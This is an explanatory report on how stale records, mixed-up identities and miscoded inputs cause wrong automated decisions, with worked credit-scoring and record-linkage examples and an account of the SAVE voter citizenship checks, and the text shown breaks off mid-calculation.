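# Data errors in automated decisions: stale records, mixed-up identities and miscoded inputs

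## What is a data error in an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines, by applying a rule or a model to stored data. Benefit agencies use such decisions to start and stop payments, lenders to approve loans, insurers to set premiums, employers to screen applicants and election offices to maintain voter lists. The software works from a record of the person, which may be wrong. For example, the address may be two years out of date, or the conviction may belong to somebody else. A data error is a fact about the person that is false, missing or misattributed in the input at the time of the decision.

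Database researchers use a similar definition. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between the intended and the actual representation of something real. In its notation, t.a.v is the value stored in column a of row t, M(t.a) is the value that would match the world, and an error exists wherever t.a.v ≠ M(t.a). A database holds only the stored value, so the correct value has to come from somewhere else. Statistical anomalies are only limited help. The catalogue lists them separately as "error indicators", possible signs of an error that need somebody's judgement to confirm. Some errors also produce no anomaly, since a paid debt that a file still lists as open looks like every other open debt.

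### One application in five steps

Joan Pereira, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a car loan of €8,000. She teaches at a secondary school on a permanent contract, has never defaulted, and moved house last year.

The bank first collects facts about Joan. She fills in a form, and the bank buys a report on her from a credit bureau, a company that gathers repayment records from lenders, shops and phone companies. Much of what the bank learns therefore comes from people who recorded it for their own purposes.

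Next, the bureau and the bank store the facts, sometimes for years. A stale record is one that was once true but that nobody updated when the facts changed. Joan owed €600 on a store card and paid it off in March. The shop never told the bureau, so her file still lists an open debt.

The bank's enquiry gives Joan Pereira's name, date of birth and address, and the credit bureau's software uses them to find her file among millions. Record matching means deciding whether two records, usually in different databases, belong to the same person. A false match links records of two different people, so that another Joan Pereira's default appears in Joan's file. A missed match leaves two records of the same person unlinked, so that a loan Joan repaid in full under her maiden name is missing from her file.

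Miscoding is the entry or conversion of a fact into the wrong category, code or field value. Decision software generally needs a value from a fixed list (permanent, fixed-term, casual, self-employed, none) rather than a statement such as "I teach chemistry at the school on Mill Road", so a clerk or a conversion program has to pick one. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives a real case from a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was literally correct, but it was the wrong code for measuring how much care the person needed.

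Finally, the software applies a rule or a model to the coded values, and the result triggers an action. The bank's system refuses the loan and sends a letter. In other systems, the action may be a flag, which marks a case as probably ineligible, fraudulent or risky.

Real systems are less tidy than this, because coding often happens during collection and a record may go through matching several times as one firm sells it to another. Property records illustrate how the faults pile up. Cotality and ATTOM, two American data brokers, gather sale records from local offices and resell them. Both also offer counties data and software for valuing homes for tax. In *Hidden Errors in Big Data*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) compared the two brokers' records with Cook County, Illinois's official records for 2018 to 2021. For 1–2% of the sales they could match, the broker's price was off by more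 than 5%, mostly by an exact ratio.

The likely cause is a faulty conversion. When a county does not supply the sale price, a broker may calculate it from the transfer tax, and 75 municipalities in Cook County set their own rates. If the broker divides the tax by a rate one and a half times the correct one, the result is exactly two-thirds of the true price, and about half of ATTOM's wrong prices had that ratio. About half of the county's sales that had no match in ATTOM's data were unmatched because the broker had misreported a characteristic, for instance by labelling an ordinary sale as a foreclosure. In two of the deeds that the researchers checked by hand, ATTOM apparently still had a price that the county had since corrected.

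### Data error, rule error, model error

A rule error, unlike a data error, is a fault in the decision rule that gives a wrong result even when every input is true. The chapter on legitimacy, drawing on Danielle Citron's work, describes how such faults arise. Programmers make mistakes when they translate a policy into code, or they find the policy vague and fill the gap with their own judgement. The policy can also be faulty before anyone codes it, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by spreading a year's income evenly over its fortnights.

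A model error is a wrong prediction by a statistical model whose inputs are correct. It can happen without anyone making a mistake, because some outcomes are hard to predict from any data. The same chapter, using child protection as its example, puts the AUC of a typical deployed model at 0.7 to 0.8. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who will have the outcome above a randomly chosen person who will not; random guessing gives 0.5. Even with correct inputs, then, such a model ranks 20 to 30% of these pairs in the wrong order.

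Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* uses "accuracy" for the legal duty that covers personal data and "statistical accuracy" for the performance of an AI system. These terms don't match data error and model error exactly, because the legal duty also covers outputs. If the bank's model labels Joan a likely defaulter, that label is personal data about her. If the label is wrong and the bank passes it to another firm, that firm now has a data error in its records.

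### The correct-the-record test

A reviewer can tell the kinds of error apart in a given case by correcting the record and running the decision again with the same rule and model. If the decision changes, the data error caused the original result. Otherwise, the rule or the model was at fault, or the decision was right.

Suppose Joan's bank uses a points rule in which every applicant starts with 100. The rule takes off 10 points for a recent move, 25 for any employment code other than "permanent", 30 for an open debt and 50 for a default in the past six years. The bank lends to applicants who score 70 or more. With correct data, Joan loses points only for her recent move, so she scores 90 and should get her loan.

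- **The paid debt.** The bureau's file still lists the store card as open. Joan scores 60 and the bank refuses. With the debt marked as paid she scores 90 and the bank lends. The cause was a stale record.
- **The namesake's default.** The file is up to date, but it contains another woman's default. Joan scores 40. Once the bureau takes the default out she is back at 90, so the false match decided the case.
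- **The wrong employment code.** A clerk picks "casual" for a teacher who once did supply work. Joan scores 65 and misses the threshold by five points. The right code brings her to 90, and the miscoding explains the refusal.

Under this test, some wrong refusals are not data errors. Suppose Joan really does have an open debt, a disputed phone bill of €12. The bank's policy is to ignore debts below €50, but the programmer left the exemption out, so she scores 60. This is a rule error, because her record contains nothing to correct and a second run would give 60 again. If the bank instead used a statistical model, and the model estimated from true inputs that Joan was likely to default when she would in fact have repaid every instalment, that would be a model error. Probably nobody would ever discover it, because the bank never lent her the money.

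The test can mislead when a file contains more than one data error. Joan scores 35 with both the paid debt and the wrong employment code on her file. Correcting only the debt raises her score to 65, and correcting only the code raises it to 60, but the bank refuses her in both cases. Someone who tried one correction at a time would conclude that neither error mattered, so the test has to correct all the false entries together. An error can also leave the decision unchanged. If the bank lent at 60 points and the wrong employment code were the only error, Joan would score 65 and get the loan.

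Researchers have run something like this test on real cases at least once. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The model turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced it in 2016, a fault caused some live database queries to return 0 for values that were not zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with scores the same model later produced from corrected inputs. The two were usually equal or very close, but in some cases the displayed score for the risk of removal from home was more than 12 points too low. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated if that score was 18 or above, so an error this large could remove the requirement.

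The fault in that episode lay in software, but it counts as a data error because the model received a false fact about a family. Some inputs differed on recalculation only because the case had changed since the decision, for instance because staff had identified a different person as the perpetrator. The test uses the facts as they stood on the day of the decision, because including what came to light later will produce too many data errors.

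Running the test also requires access to the record and to the rule or model, and the person concerned usually has neither. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone provider had refused a customer a ten-euro contract because of a credit assessment. As heise online reported in *ECJ: Credit rating agencies must justify decisions on request*, the data that the credit agency disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness. She could not tell whether some undisclosed input was false or the scoring itself had gone wrong. The Court held that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is nearly the same as the test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the assessment itself counted as an automated decision because it drove the refusal. The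 test should therefore be run at the agency that computed the score.

### True records and absent records

Some cases fall between data error and rule error, such as when someone uses a true record for a purpose it was not collected for. For example, a parcel company correctly lists Joan's sister's flat as one of Joan's delivery addresses, and a lender buys the file and assumes she lives there. The UK tax authority did something similar when it treated unused airline bookings as a sign that families had emigrated, as The Detail reported in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

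Whether this is a data error or a fault in the rule depends on the input the rule receives. If the lender copies the flat into a field called "home address", the input is false and the case is a data error, specifically a miscoding. If the field still reads "delivery address" and the rule treats any new delivery address as a house move, every input is true and the rule is at fault. Data protection law defines inaccuracy more broadly. The UK GDPR, as quoted by Bird & Bird in *ICO's third consultation on generative AI*, requires organisations to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". On that reading, the same record can be accurate for the parcel company and inaccurate for the lender.

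The other difficult case is a missing record that a system treats as proof that something did not happen. Bhadauria and colleagues call one form of it a disguised missing value, such as "Unknown" or −99 in a field where the true value is absent. Allegheny's false zeros were harder to notice than a −99 would be, because "no previous referrals" is an ordinary and reassuring entry in a family's history. Entirely missing rows are harder still, because comparing the existing rows with the world cannot reveal them. To define them, the catalogue has to use a second function that gives the full set of people or events a table should contain.

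Whether a missing record causes a data error depends on whether the input is true. Suppose Joan has repaid loans abroad, where the credit bureau has no sources. If the bank's system turns "no file found" into "number of loans repaid: 0", it has created a data error. If the field keeps "no file found" and the bank's rule refuses everyone with that entry, the input is true, and refusing a reliable borrower is a rule error.

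### The person's record and the training data

A machine-learned model depends on two sets of data, which writers often confuse. The training data are the past cases developers used to build the model. The input data are the record of the person it is now making a prediction about. False entries in the training data can produce a model that makes wrong predictions about people whose own records are accurate. In this report, those wrong predictions are model errors. Correcting Joan's record would not fix such an error; the developers would have to correct the training data and retrain the model.

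*Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023) shows how easily errors in training data can be confused with errors in input data. It warns that errors in training data will carry over into a model's output, then discusses an Illinois model that failed to rate two children as high risk, which officials blamed on an error in the data fed into it. The paper concludes that individuals' records should be linked more carefully across databases, which is advice about input data. The officials' explanation may well be right, but the paper reports it second-hand and describes no recalculation like Allegheny's.

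In *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) put false values into the training data, the data to be classified, or both, to separate the effects of the two kinds of error. They used three datasets, including one of 1,000 loans that a southern German bank made in the 1970s. They tested five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and measured each by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier's labels agree with the truth. False values in the training data affected the classifiers unevenly. On the loan data, the neural network lost more than 10% of its score when only a small share of the values were false, while the other classifiers' scores did not fall much until the share was larger.

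When the training data were clean but the input contained false values, performance fell much more regularly, in a roughly straight line, and simple and complex classifiers declined at about the same rate. One would expect this, because a hand-written rule and a neural network both receive "default: yes" as a given and have no second source to check it against. The experiment did not include hand-written rules, so the comparison with them rests on that reasoning.

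The average losses were modest. When the quality of the input values fell by half, the linear models lost about 10% of their score. Missing values did more damage, and enough of them made the classifiers perform worse than a dummy that always picks the most common answer, though the damage was smaller when the training data also had gaps. But Budach and colleagues spread their errors at random over many fields and people, so we can learn little from their averages about any one refusal. Joan's false default, for example, was in the one field that took fifty points off her score.

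## How do records go out of date?

Joan Pereira's store-card entry was correct when it was recorded and became false later. The same can happen to any stored fact that can change. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly these errors build up.

### A model of staleness

Suppose a fact changes at rate a per year, so that in any short period dt a fraction a·dt of the correct records become false. If nobody updates anything, the stale share after t years is

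S(t) = 1 − e^(−at)

At a = 0.1, about 10% of the records are wrong after one year and 39% after five. The increase slows over time because a record that is already wrong can't become wrong again.

Most organisations do hear about some changes. Let b be the yearly rate at which somebody refreshes a stale record. Records then go stale at a(1 − S) per year and come right again at bS per year. The two flows balance at

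S* = a/(a + b)

If accurate records go stale at a rate of a = 0.1 per year and the organisation refreshes stale ones at a rate of b = 0.5 per year, a stale record lasts two years on average, and about 17% of the file is wrong at any time. To halve that share, the organisation would have to raise b to 1.1, refreshing stale records more than twice as fast.

In the US Census Bureau's 2021 Current Population Survey, 8.4% of people lived at a different address from the year before, a record low. If everyone moved at that rate and nobody reported it, 36% of recorded addresses would be wrong after five years. With b = 0.5, the long-run share would be about 15%.

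The five-year figure is probably too high, because the same people tend to move repeatedly. If half the population never moved and the other half moved at twice the average rate, 30% of all addresses would be wrong after five years rather than 36%, but they would all belong to the mobile half, where the share would be 60%. The average error rate for a whole file can therefore look tolerable even when many of the records for renters and young adults are wrong.

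### Fields that err in one direction

For most decisions, a new address is neither better nor worse than an old one. But some fields change mainly in the person's favour. Immigrants become citizens, and few citizens ever stop being citizens. Borrowers pay off debts. Out-of-date entries in these fields are therefore mostly unfavourable, and the errors affect people whose position has improved.

A hypothetical file of a million people correctly lists 950,000 as citizens and 50,000 as noncitizens. If the noncitizens naturalise at a rate of 0.05 per year and nobody updates their entries, about 11,000 entries will be false after five years. These make up 1.1% of the file but 22% of the "noncitizen" entries, and every error disadvantages the person listed.

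Checking citizenship records against a voter roll makes the problem worse. People generally register to vote after they naturalise, so the "noncitizen" records that match registered voters are the ones most likely to be stale. This is one way that most flags can be wrong even when few people are flagged. Since 2025 the United States has been running this comparison on tens of millions of voters.

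### How SAVE came to use Social Security records

The federal government created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) in 1986 to check the immigration status of people who applied for benefits, according to Texas Public Radio's *Voting rights groups sue Texas over alleged illegal voter purge* (2026). U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. Until 2025, SAVE covered only immigrants who had dealt with DHS. Election officials could use it, but they had to pay, look up one person at a time and supply an immigration number that voters don't give when they register.

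In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. ProPublica reported that an agreement of 15 May added Social Security records on hundreds of millions of people and allowed bulk searches by Social Security number. A joint investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that a USCIS official later told activists his team had tested the new version and released it to users in two weeks.

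Social Security's citizenship field was a poor choice for this purpose. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they naturalise. Until 2024 the agency changed the entry only when the person brought proof to a local office, and few people had a reason to go before they lost their card or claimed a pension. In the model, b was close to zero for most of a working life. The agency then began to update the field automatically from DHS records, but the Trump administration suspended those updates in March 2025, two months before it connected the field to SAVE. This history comes from *Trump Administration’s Legally Dubious Misuse of Social Security Data*, a critical account by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank. Putterman (2026), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, also found that the agency had relied on people to report changes in person.

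SAVE checks the Social Security field first, and if that doesn't show a citizen, DHS searches its other databases. A stale record therefore leads to a false flag only if the second search also fails to find the person's citizenship. Some of the best evidence of naturalisation is in DHS's own files, but a USCIS employee told Missouri officials that SAVE could not search those files without the person's DHS number, which staff can't always find.

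A child who immigrates as a permanent resident can become a citizen automatically through a parent, without anyone filing anything, so government databases may still list the child as a green-card holder. The Washington Times (2026) reported that USCIS named this among the most common reasons its staff wrongly identify people as noncitizens.

### Texas

Texas was among the first states to run its whole voter roll through the new system. In October 2025 the state announced that SAVE had flagged 2,724 of more than 18 million voters, or 0.015%, as potential noncitizens. Counties were to investigate the flagged voters and write to them. Voters who did not answer within 30 days would lose their registration, but proof of citizenship would restore it immediately, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database*.

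Anthony Nel, a 29-year-old in Denton County, near Dallas, received one of these letters. He came from South Africa and had become a citizen as a teenager, more than a decade earlier. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* reports that the county cancelled his registration because he did not send proof in time. Of the 84 people the county wrote to, 14 had proved their citizenship by December 2025, though The Texas Tribune later put that number at 12. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election staff had registered them anyway. The county cancelled the other 56 registrations, including Nel's, because those voters had not responded.

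The share of false flags in Texas depended heavily on how thoroughly officials checked. In early 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 counties that had sent letters or checked driver's licence records, and found that just over 5% of the flagged voters had proved to be citizens. By September, the state had confirmed that nearly 600 of the 2,724 flagged voters, about a fifth, were citizens, according to *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026).

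The difference probably comes mostly from one extra check. The Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driver's licences, asks people who register to vote through it for proof of citizenship and keeps copies of the documents. A copy of a passport is an independent source, meaning evidence about the person that does not come from the record in question. The state did not consult DPS before it sent out the lists. Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, said her office had not expected much difference between DPS and SAVE because DPS already used SAVE. She added that DPS staff would have had to look up each record by hand. Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters* (2026) reported her remarks in May, when the statewide check was under way. Two months later, she told counties to immediately reinstate anyone they had removed who had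 shown DPS proof of citizenship.

The list did contain noncitizens. Texas referred 117 people, about 4% of the total, for investigation of possible illegal voting. Roughly 2,000 others were neither confirmed as citizens nor referred. Some were presumably noncitizens registered by mistake, as in Denton, and some may be citizens who never answered, so a fifth is the minimum share of false flags.

### Missouri

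Missouri began with about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt. In November 2025 the state sent counties the names that SAVE had flagged and told clerks to bar those voters from voting while it checked the results. Boone County's list had 74 names. The second was that of a man whom one of the clerk's staff had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony.

In January 2026 the state issued shorter lists. St. Louis County's fell from 691 people to 133, and Boone County's fell from 74 to 33, so more than half of the people on Boone County's first list were citizens. USCIS had told the state that DHS gained access to passport data between an early search and a later one. Passport data are more up to date for some naturalised citizens, but they help only people who have obtained a passport.

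These percentages are not comparable with the Texas figure because Missouri had picked its voters in advance and acted on an earlier version of the results, and the January lists were also provisional. But the Boone County results do show that a large share of the flags could disappear when DHS added one more database, even though nothing about the voters had changed.

### The Travis County figures

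Travis County, which includes Austin, has become the standard example on both sides of the argument, but reports give at least three different error counts. The Washington Times reported that DPS had previously verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 flagged voters. KSAT, a San Antonio broadcaster, reported that "about a quarter" had registered at DPS and that 11 were confirmed citizens. *Brief of Travis County Tax Assessor-Collector*, a court brief by two county officials, Israel and Limon-Mercado (2026), makes it possible to reconcile these counts.

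| Voters | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 97 | Everyone in the county whom SAVE flagged |
| 26 | People who registered to vote at DPS, which asks for proof of citizenship |
| 39 | People who registered elsewhere but had a licence number on file, so that the state had already compared their records with DPS data |
| 65 | The sum of the 26 and the 39 |
| 11 | People for whom DPS turned out to hold proof of citizenship |
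| 20 | Others who registered after their dealings with DPS, and may have naturalised in between |

The 65 had been through some earlier check, which is weaker than proof. The 11 confirmed errors make up 11% of the list. If all of the 20 had also naturalised, the share would be 32%. The DPS documents don't settle the question for the other 66 voters.

The 20 also show that DPS records have the same weakness as Social Security's. DPS does not update its entry when a licence holder becomes a citizen. So while a passport copy in its files is good evidence that someone is a citizen, an old green card is poor evidence that the person still isn't one. An agency that checks one stale database against another may find the same outdated status in both and wrongly conclude that the voter is not a citizen.

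### How accurate is SAVE?

USCIS told Congress in 2026 that its staff got the right answer in 98% of manual checks in 2025, down from 99% in 2024. It also cut its target from 99% to 97%. It said cases had become more complex and it had lost many experienced employees. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the system, told The Washington Times that 98% was good for a government programme.

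The 98% does not contradict the Texas results, because the two figures have different denominators. The 98% covers all the manual checks staff make when SAVE fails to confirm somebody who claims to be a citizen, including checks that end up confirming citizenship. The Texas figure covers only the people still on the list at the end. Comparing the two would require knowing the number of manual checks and their outcomes. In September 2026, the groups suing the government told the Supreme Court that the government had still not released an error rate for SAVE.

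The government's main defence is that SAVE does not decide who may vote. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, said the agency confirms citizenship where it can and leaves the rest to the states. In court, federal lawyers argued that there was no reason to think state officials would remove citizens haphazardly. The agreements with the states also require them to check further on anyone SAVE does not show to be a citizen, and then to contact the voter. Texas left those checks to its counties, and some, unsure how to investigate, just sent the letters. A spokesperson for the Texas Secretary of State told The Texas Tribune in 2025 that counties had proved the citizenship of "a handful" of voters, and that this showed the process was working. By April 2026 the Secretary of State, Jane Nelson, was asking USCIS to make sure it used the most accurate data, although she still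 called SAVE critically important.

A stronger point in SAVE's favour is that it gets most cases right. By late August 2025 it had identified 96.3% of the voters it checked as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens, with most of the rest unresolved. It has also found more than 330,000 dead people on voter rolls. Those registrations are stale too, but the error is in the opposite direction, because a missing death record leaves a registration active.

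### The courts

In June 2026 Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the overhauled version of SAVE. She found that the way it pooled and disclosed personal data broke the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and she wrote that officials had used citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. The Texas Tribune's *Ruling that blocks use of SAVE system won't help flagged voters* (2026) explained that the order did not help the estimated 24,000 voters SAVE had already flagged, because states could go on investigating them. In July another federal judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana under an earlier settlement.

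On 25 September the Supreme Court stayed Sooknanan's order by six votes to three. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. The majority reasoned that the law still permits inquiries into individual voters in that period, and that the order was preventing the government from helping with those inquiries. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, saying the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens. By then the government had counted 28,635 flags among more than 65 million voters. The stay lets the system run while the case continues, but does not settle whether the overhaul was lawful.

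States used the system again before the November midterms. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026). In January, Utah reported one confirmed noncitizen after months of reviewing its roll of two million. It later sent ballots with only the federal races to more than 4,000 voters who had not answered its letters. Many of the people Utah wrote to were older voters who had registered when the state asked for no documents, so their records were incomplete rather than stale.

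Sooknanan ruled against the government again in October, this time over a Justice Department programme that collected state voter rolls, ran them through SAVE and told states whom to remove. Latina Lista's *Since When Is Registering to Vote a Red Flag?* (2026) described the ruling, citing Reuters. The Supreme Court then scheduled argument for 8 December in an Arizona case whose issues include whether states may remove suspected noncitizens during the 90-day period.

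### Old addresses and unanswered letters

The letter sent to a flagged voter is meant to correct an outdated citizenship record, but the address it goes to may also be outdated. In Denton County, 56 people lost their registrations for not responding, and the letters to five of them had come back as undeliverable. Texas law requires officials to cancel a registration if the voter does not respond within 30 days or if the post office returns the letter with no forwarding address.

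The same thing happened on a much larger scale in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. States normally renew each person's coverage once a year, which is also a chance to correct the address. From March 2020 to March 2023, the federal government paid states extra to keep people enrolled, and many people went three years without a renewal. At the Census Bureau's annual moving rate of 8.4%, about 23% of addresses would be out of date after three years if nobody reported a move. Medicaid members probably move more than average, although some will have told the agency.

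Even before the pandemic, Colorado officials estimated that about 15% of the letters from the state's public assistance programmes came back as undeliverable.

When renewals restarted, a state would first try to confirm that a person still qualified using data it already held, such as wage records. If that failed, it posted a form with a deadline. A form sent to an old address either came back or went to someone else's home. Once the deadline passed, the system recorded that the member had not responded, and the state ended the coverage. The record of no response was accurate, but it resulted from an outdated address.

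More than 25 million people had lost Medicaid coverage by September 2024, according to a tracker kept by KFF, a health policy research organisation. In 69% of cases the reason was procedural, meaning that the state had not completed the renewal, usually because a form or document was missing. These cases include people who received the form and ignored it, some of whom had found other insurance or knew they earned too much, so the figure does not measure how many addresses were stale. A 2022 forecast by the US Department of Health and Human Services is a better guide to the number of wrong results. The department expected about 15 million people to leave the programme, 6.8 million of whom would still be eligible. But the forecast relied on past patterns of coverage loss and did not separate old addresses from other obstacles such as confusing forms.

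Congress had tried to limit the damage by requiring states that took the extra money to look for newer contact details, and to try another channel, such as the phone, before ending someone's coverage over a returned letter. That protects people whose letters come back. But if a new tenant throws the letter away, the agency gets no reply and cannot tell whether the member has moved, doesn't care or is in hospital.

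The correct-the-record test is hard to apply to cases like these. With Nel, a reviewer can change "noncitizen" to "citizen" and see that SAVE would not have flagged him. But correcting a Medicaid member's address only ensures that the form reaches her, and the reviewer still has to guess whether she would have filled it in. The rule is also partly to blame, since a state that looked further when a member didn't reply would make fewer wrong decisions from the same stale addresses.

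### Paid debts that still look open

The record of Joan's store card went out of date in a simpler way. Lenders typically report to credit bureaus once a month, so most repayments appear within a few weeks. The long delays come from creditors that have stopped reporting regularly. A shop may close, change its software or sell the debt to a collection agency. If it sells the debt, the same €600 may appear twice in Joan's file, once from the shop and once from the collector. When she pays the collector, the collector reports the payment, but the shop's entry still shows the debt as unpaid.

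A few such creditors can account for most of the problem. Suppose that 95% of paid debts are updated at the next monthly report, after half a month on average, and that the other 5% are never updated and stay on file for six years, the usual period for a default in Britain. The average debt then looks open for about four months after it is paid, and nearly 90% of that time comes from the 5%. A bureau could double the speed of its monthly reporting and hardly change the average.

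Joan lost the car loan because of a single stale entry. An out-of-date record matters even more for some American patients, because since July 2022 the three large US credit bureaus have deleted medical debts in collection once the patient pays. A stale file still shows as unpaid a debt that should no longer appear at all.

The file often includes the date of the creditor's last report, which is a clue to whether the balance is still correct. A balance that a shop reported last week is probably real. If the shop used to report every month but has sent nothing for over a year, the balance is worth checking by phone. Joan's bank can't act on that difference because its points rule checks whether the debt is listed as open and ignores the date.

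## How does one person get another person's record?

One of Joan Pereira's refusals came from a default that belonged to another woman of the same name. The lender's report of the default was current and correct, but the credit bureau's software put it in the wrong woman's file.

Bureaus attach records to the wrong person mostly because many lenders, courts and phone companies don't identify people by a shared number, and because people mistype the numbers that do exist. The bureaus' software therefore has to match records using a few imperfect details, such as a name, a date of birth and an old address.

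### From raw records to candidate pairs

The software first cleans the fields, so that differences in format don't look like differences between people. It puts dates into one layout, strips out accents and punctuation, and may replace "Joanie" with "Joan".

Cleaning data also means finding placeholder values that look like real ones. In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues found that 14% of the 2012 vote records in a national American file gave a birthday on the first of a month. If births were spread evenly over the year, the share would be about 3%. Election officials sometimes enter the first of the month when they don't know the real date, so two strangers with the same name can appear to share a birthday. The researchers dropped these records from their main analysis, but an agency that keeps them will get extra false matches.

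Next, the software chooses which pairs to compare. Suppose a bureau with 10 million files receives a million new records. Comparing every record with every file would take 10 trillion comparisons, so the software compares only pairs that already agree on something, such as the year of birth. Specialists call this blocking. It causes missed matches that no later step can repair. If a clerk types Joan's birth year as 1958 instead of 1985, the software never compares the new record with her file.

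The software then compares each remaining pair of records field by field. Some comparisons require exact agreement. Others accept a similar spelling (Pereira and Perreira) or a match on part of a field, such as the month and year of birth, as *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) explains. The software then has to turn the resulting list of agreements and disagreements into a single score.

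### The Fellegi–Sunter score

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard scoring method in 1969, and it is still in wide use. It needs two probabilities for each field:

- m is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors.
- u is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

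If the two records agree on the field, the pair gains log₂(m/u) points. If they disagree, it gains log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) points, normally a negative number. The software adds up the points for all the fields, and each point in the total doubles the odds that the records belong to one person.

Developers who know which pairs in a set truly match can count how often each field agrees among the matches and among the non-matches, as in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020). Otherwise they generally use expectation–maximisation, an algorithm that guesses which pairs match, estimates m and u from that guess, uses the estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stabilise.

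The table gives invented values for Joan Pereira, whose surname belongs to one person in 100, and Joan Zwetsloot, whose surname belongs to one in 100,000.

| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname Pereira | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 | −4.31 |
| Surname Zwetsloot | 0.95 | 0.00001 | +16.54 | −4.32 |
| First name Joan | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 | −4.31 |
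| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.000055 | +14.11 | −5.06 |
| Postcode | 0.85 | 0.001 | +9.73 | −2.74 |

A lender reports a default by a Joan Pereira. The report matches our Joan's file on first name, surname and date of birth, but gives a different postcode. The pair scores 6.57 + 7.57 + 14.11 − 2.74, or about 25.5. The same pattern for Joan Zwetsloot scores about 35.5.

Whether a score of 25.5 is enough depends on how many other people the record could belong to. If the bureau has 10 million files and exactly one is the right one, the odds that any particular file is right start at about 1 to 10 million. A score of 25.5 multiplies those odds by about 48 million, to 4.8 to 1, so roughly one such link in six would be false. For Joan Zwetsloot, the same evidence is a thousand times stronger because her surname is rarer, and the odds are 4,800 to 1.

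Goel and colleagues note that most record-linkage models consider only how well two fields agree and ignore the values themselves. Such a model gives a match on a common surname the same weight as a match on a rare one, so it is too confident that records sharing a common name belong to the same person.

Adding up the points also assumes that, for two different people, agreement on one field doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Fellegi and Sunter made this assumption to estimate m and u, according to the review *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). The assumption fails for families. Twins, for example, have the same birth date, usually the same surname and often the same postcode. If Joan had a twin sister living nearby, their records would disagree only on the first name and score 26.1, which is more than Joan's own records score after she moves house.

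### Where to set the threshold

One common rule uses two thresholds. The software links pairs of records above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. As *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains, Fellegi and Sunter proved that this rule sends the fewest pairs to review for any chosen rates of false and missed matches. A firm that wants no manual review can use one threshold, but it must accept more false matches or more missed ones.

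The next table applies the weights above to new records about people called Joan Pereira in the bureau with 10 million files. It leaves out pairs lost through blocking.

| Threshold | What the software accepts | Right file missed | Wrong files linked per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Agreement on all four fields | 26% | 0.03 |
| 25 | Also agreement on the birth date and any two other fields | 4.6% | 36 |
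| 15 | Also the same full name and postcode with a different birth date, or the same birth date and postcode with different names | 2.1% | 1,075 |

Lowering the threshold from 30 to 25 prevents most missed matches but produces 36 false ones per 1,000 records. Lowering it further to 15 finds only another 2.5% of the right files and multiplies the false matches by 30, so that each new record ends up in at least one stranger's file on average. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common the name is. If Joan Pereira and Joan Zwetsloot have both moved, software with a threshold of 30 finds only Zwetsloot's file.

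A designer can also prevent the software from linking one record to several people. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* describes a common procedure that sorts the pairs by score, links the highest-scoring pair, removes both of its records from the list and repeats. This prevents one default from appearing in five files. But if the person who defaulted has no file at the bureau, the software will link the default to the remaining stranger with the highest score, if that score is above the threshold.

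Missed matches harm people too. They can hide a loan that Joan repaid, and in the Indian state of West Bengal they cast doubt on genuine voters' registrations.

### How often do namesakes share a birth date?

A name and a date of birth together seem close to unique. If people with a given name were born evenly over 50 years, the chance that any two of them share a birth date is only 1 in 18,262 (50 × 365.25 days). But a large database contains a great many pairs. With 1,000 people of one name, the number of pairs is

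1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

and 499,500 / 18,262 ≈ 27 of them share a birth date. For each of the 1,000, the chance that at least one of the other 999 has the same birth date is

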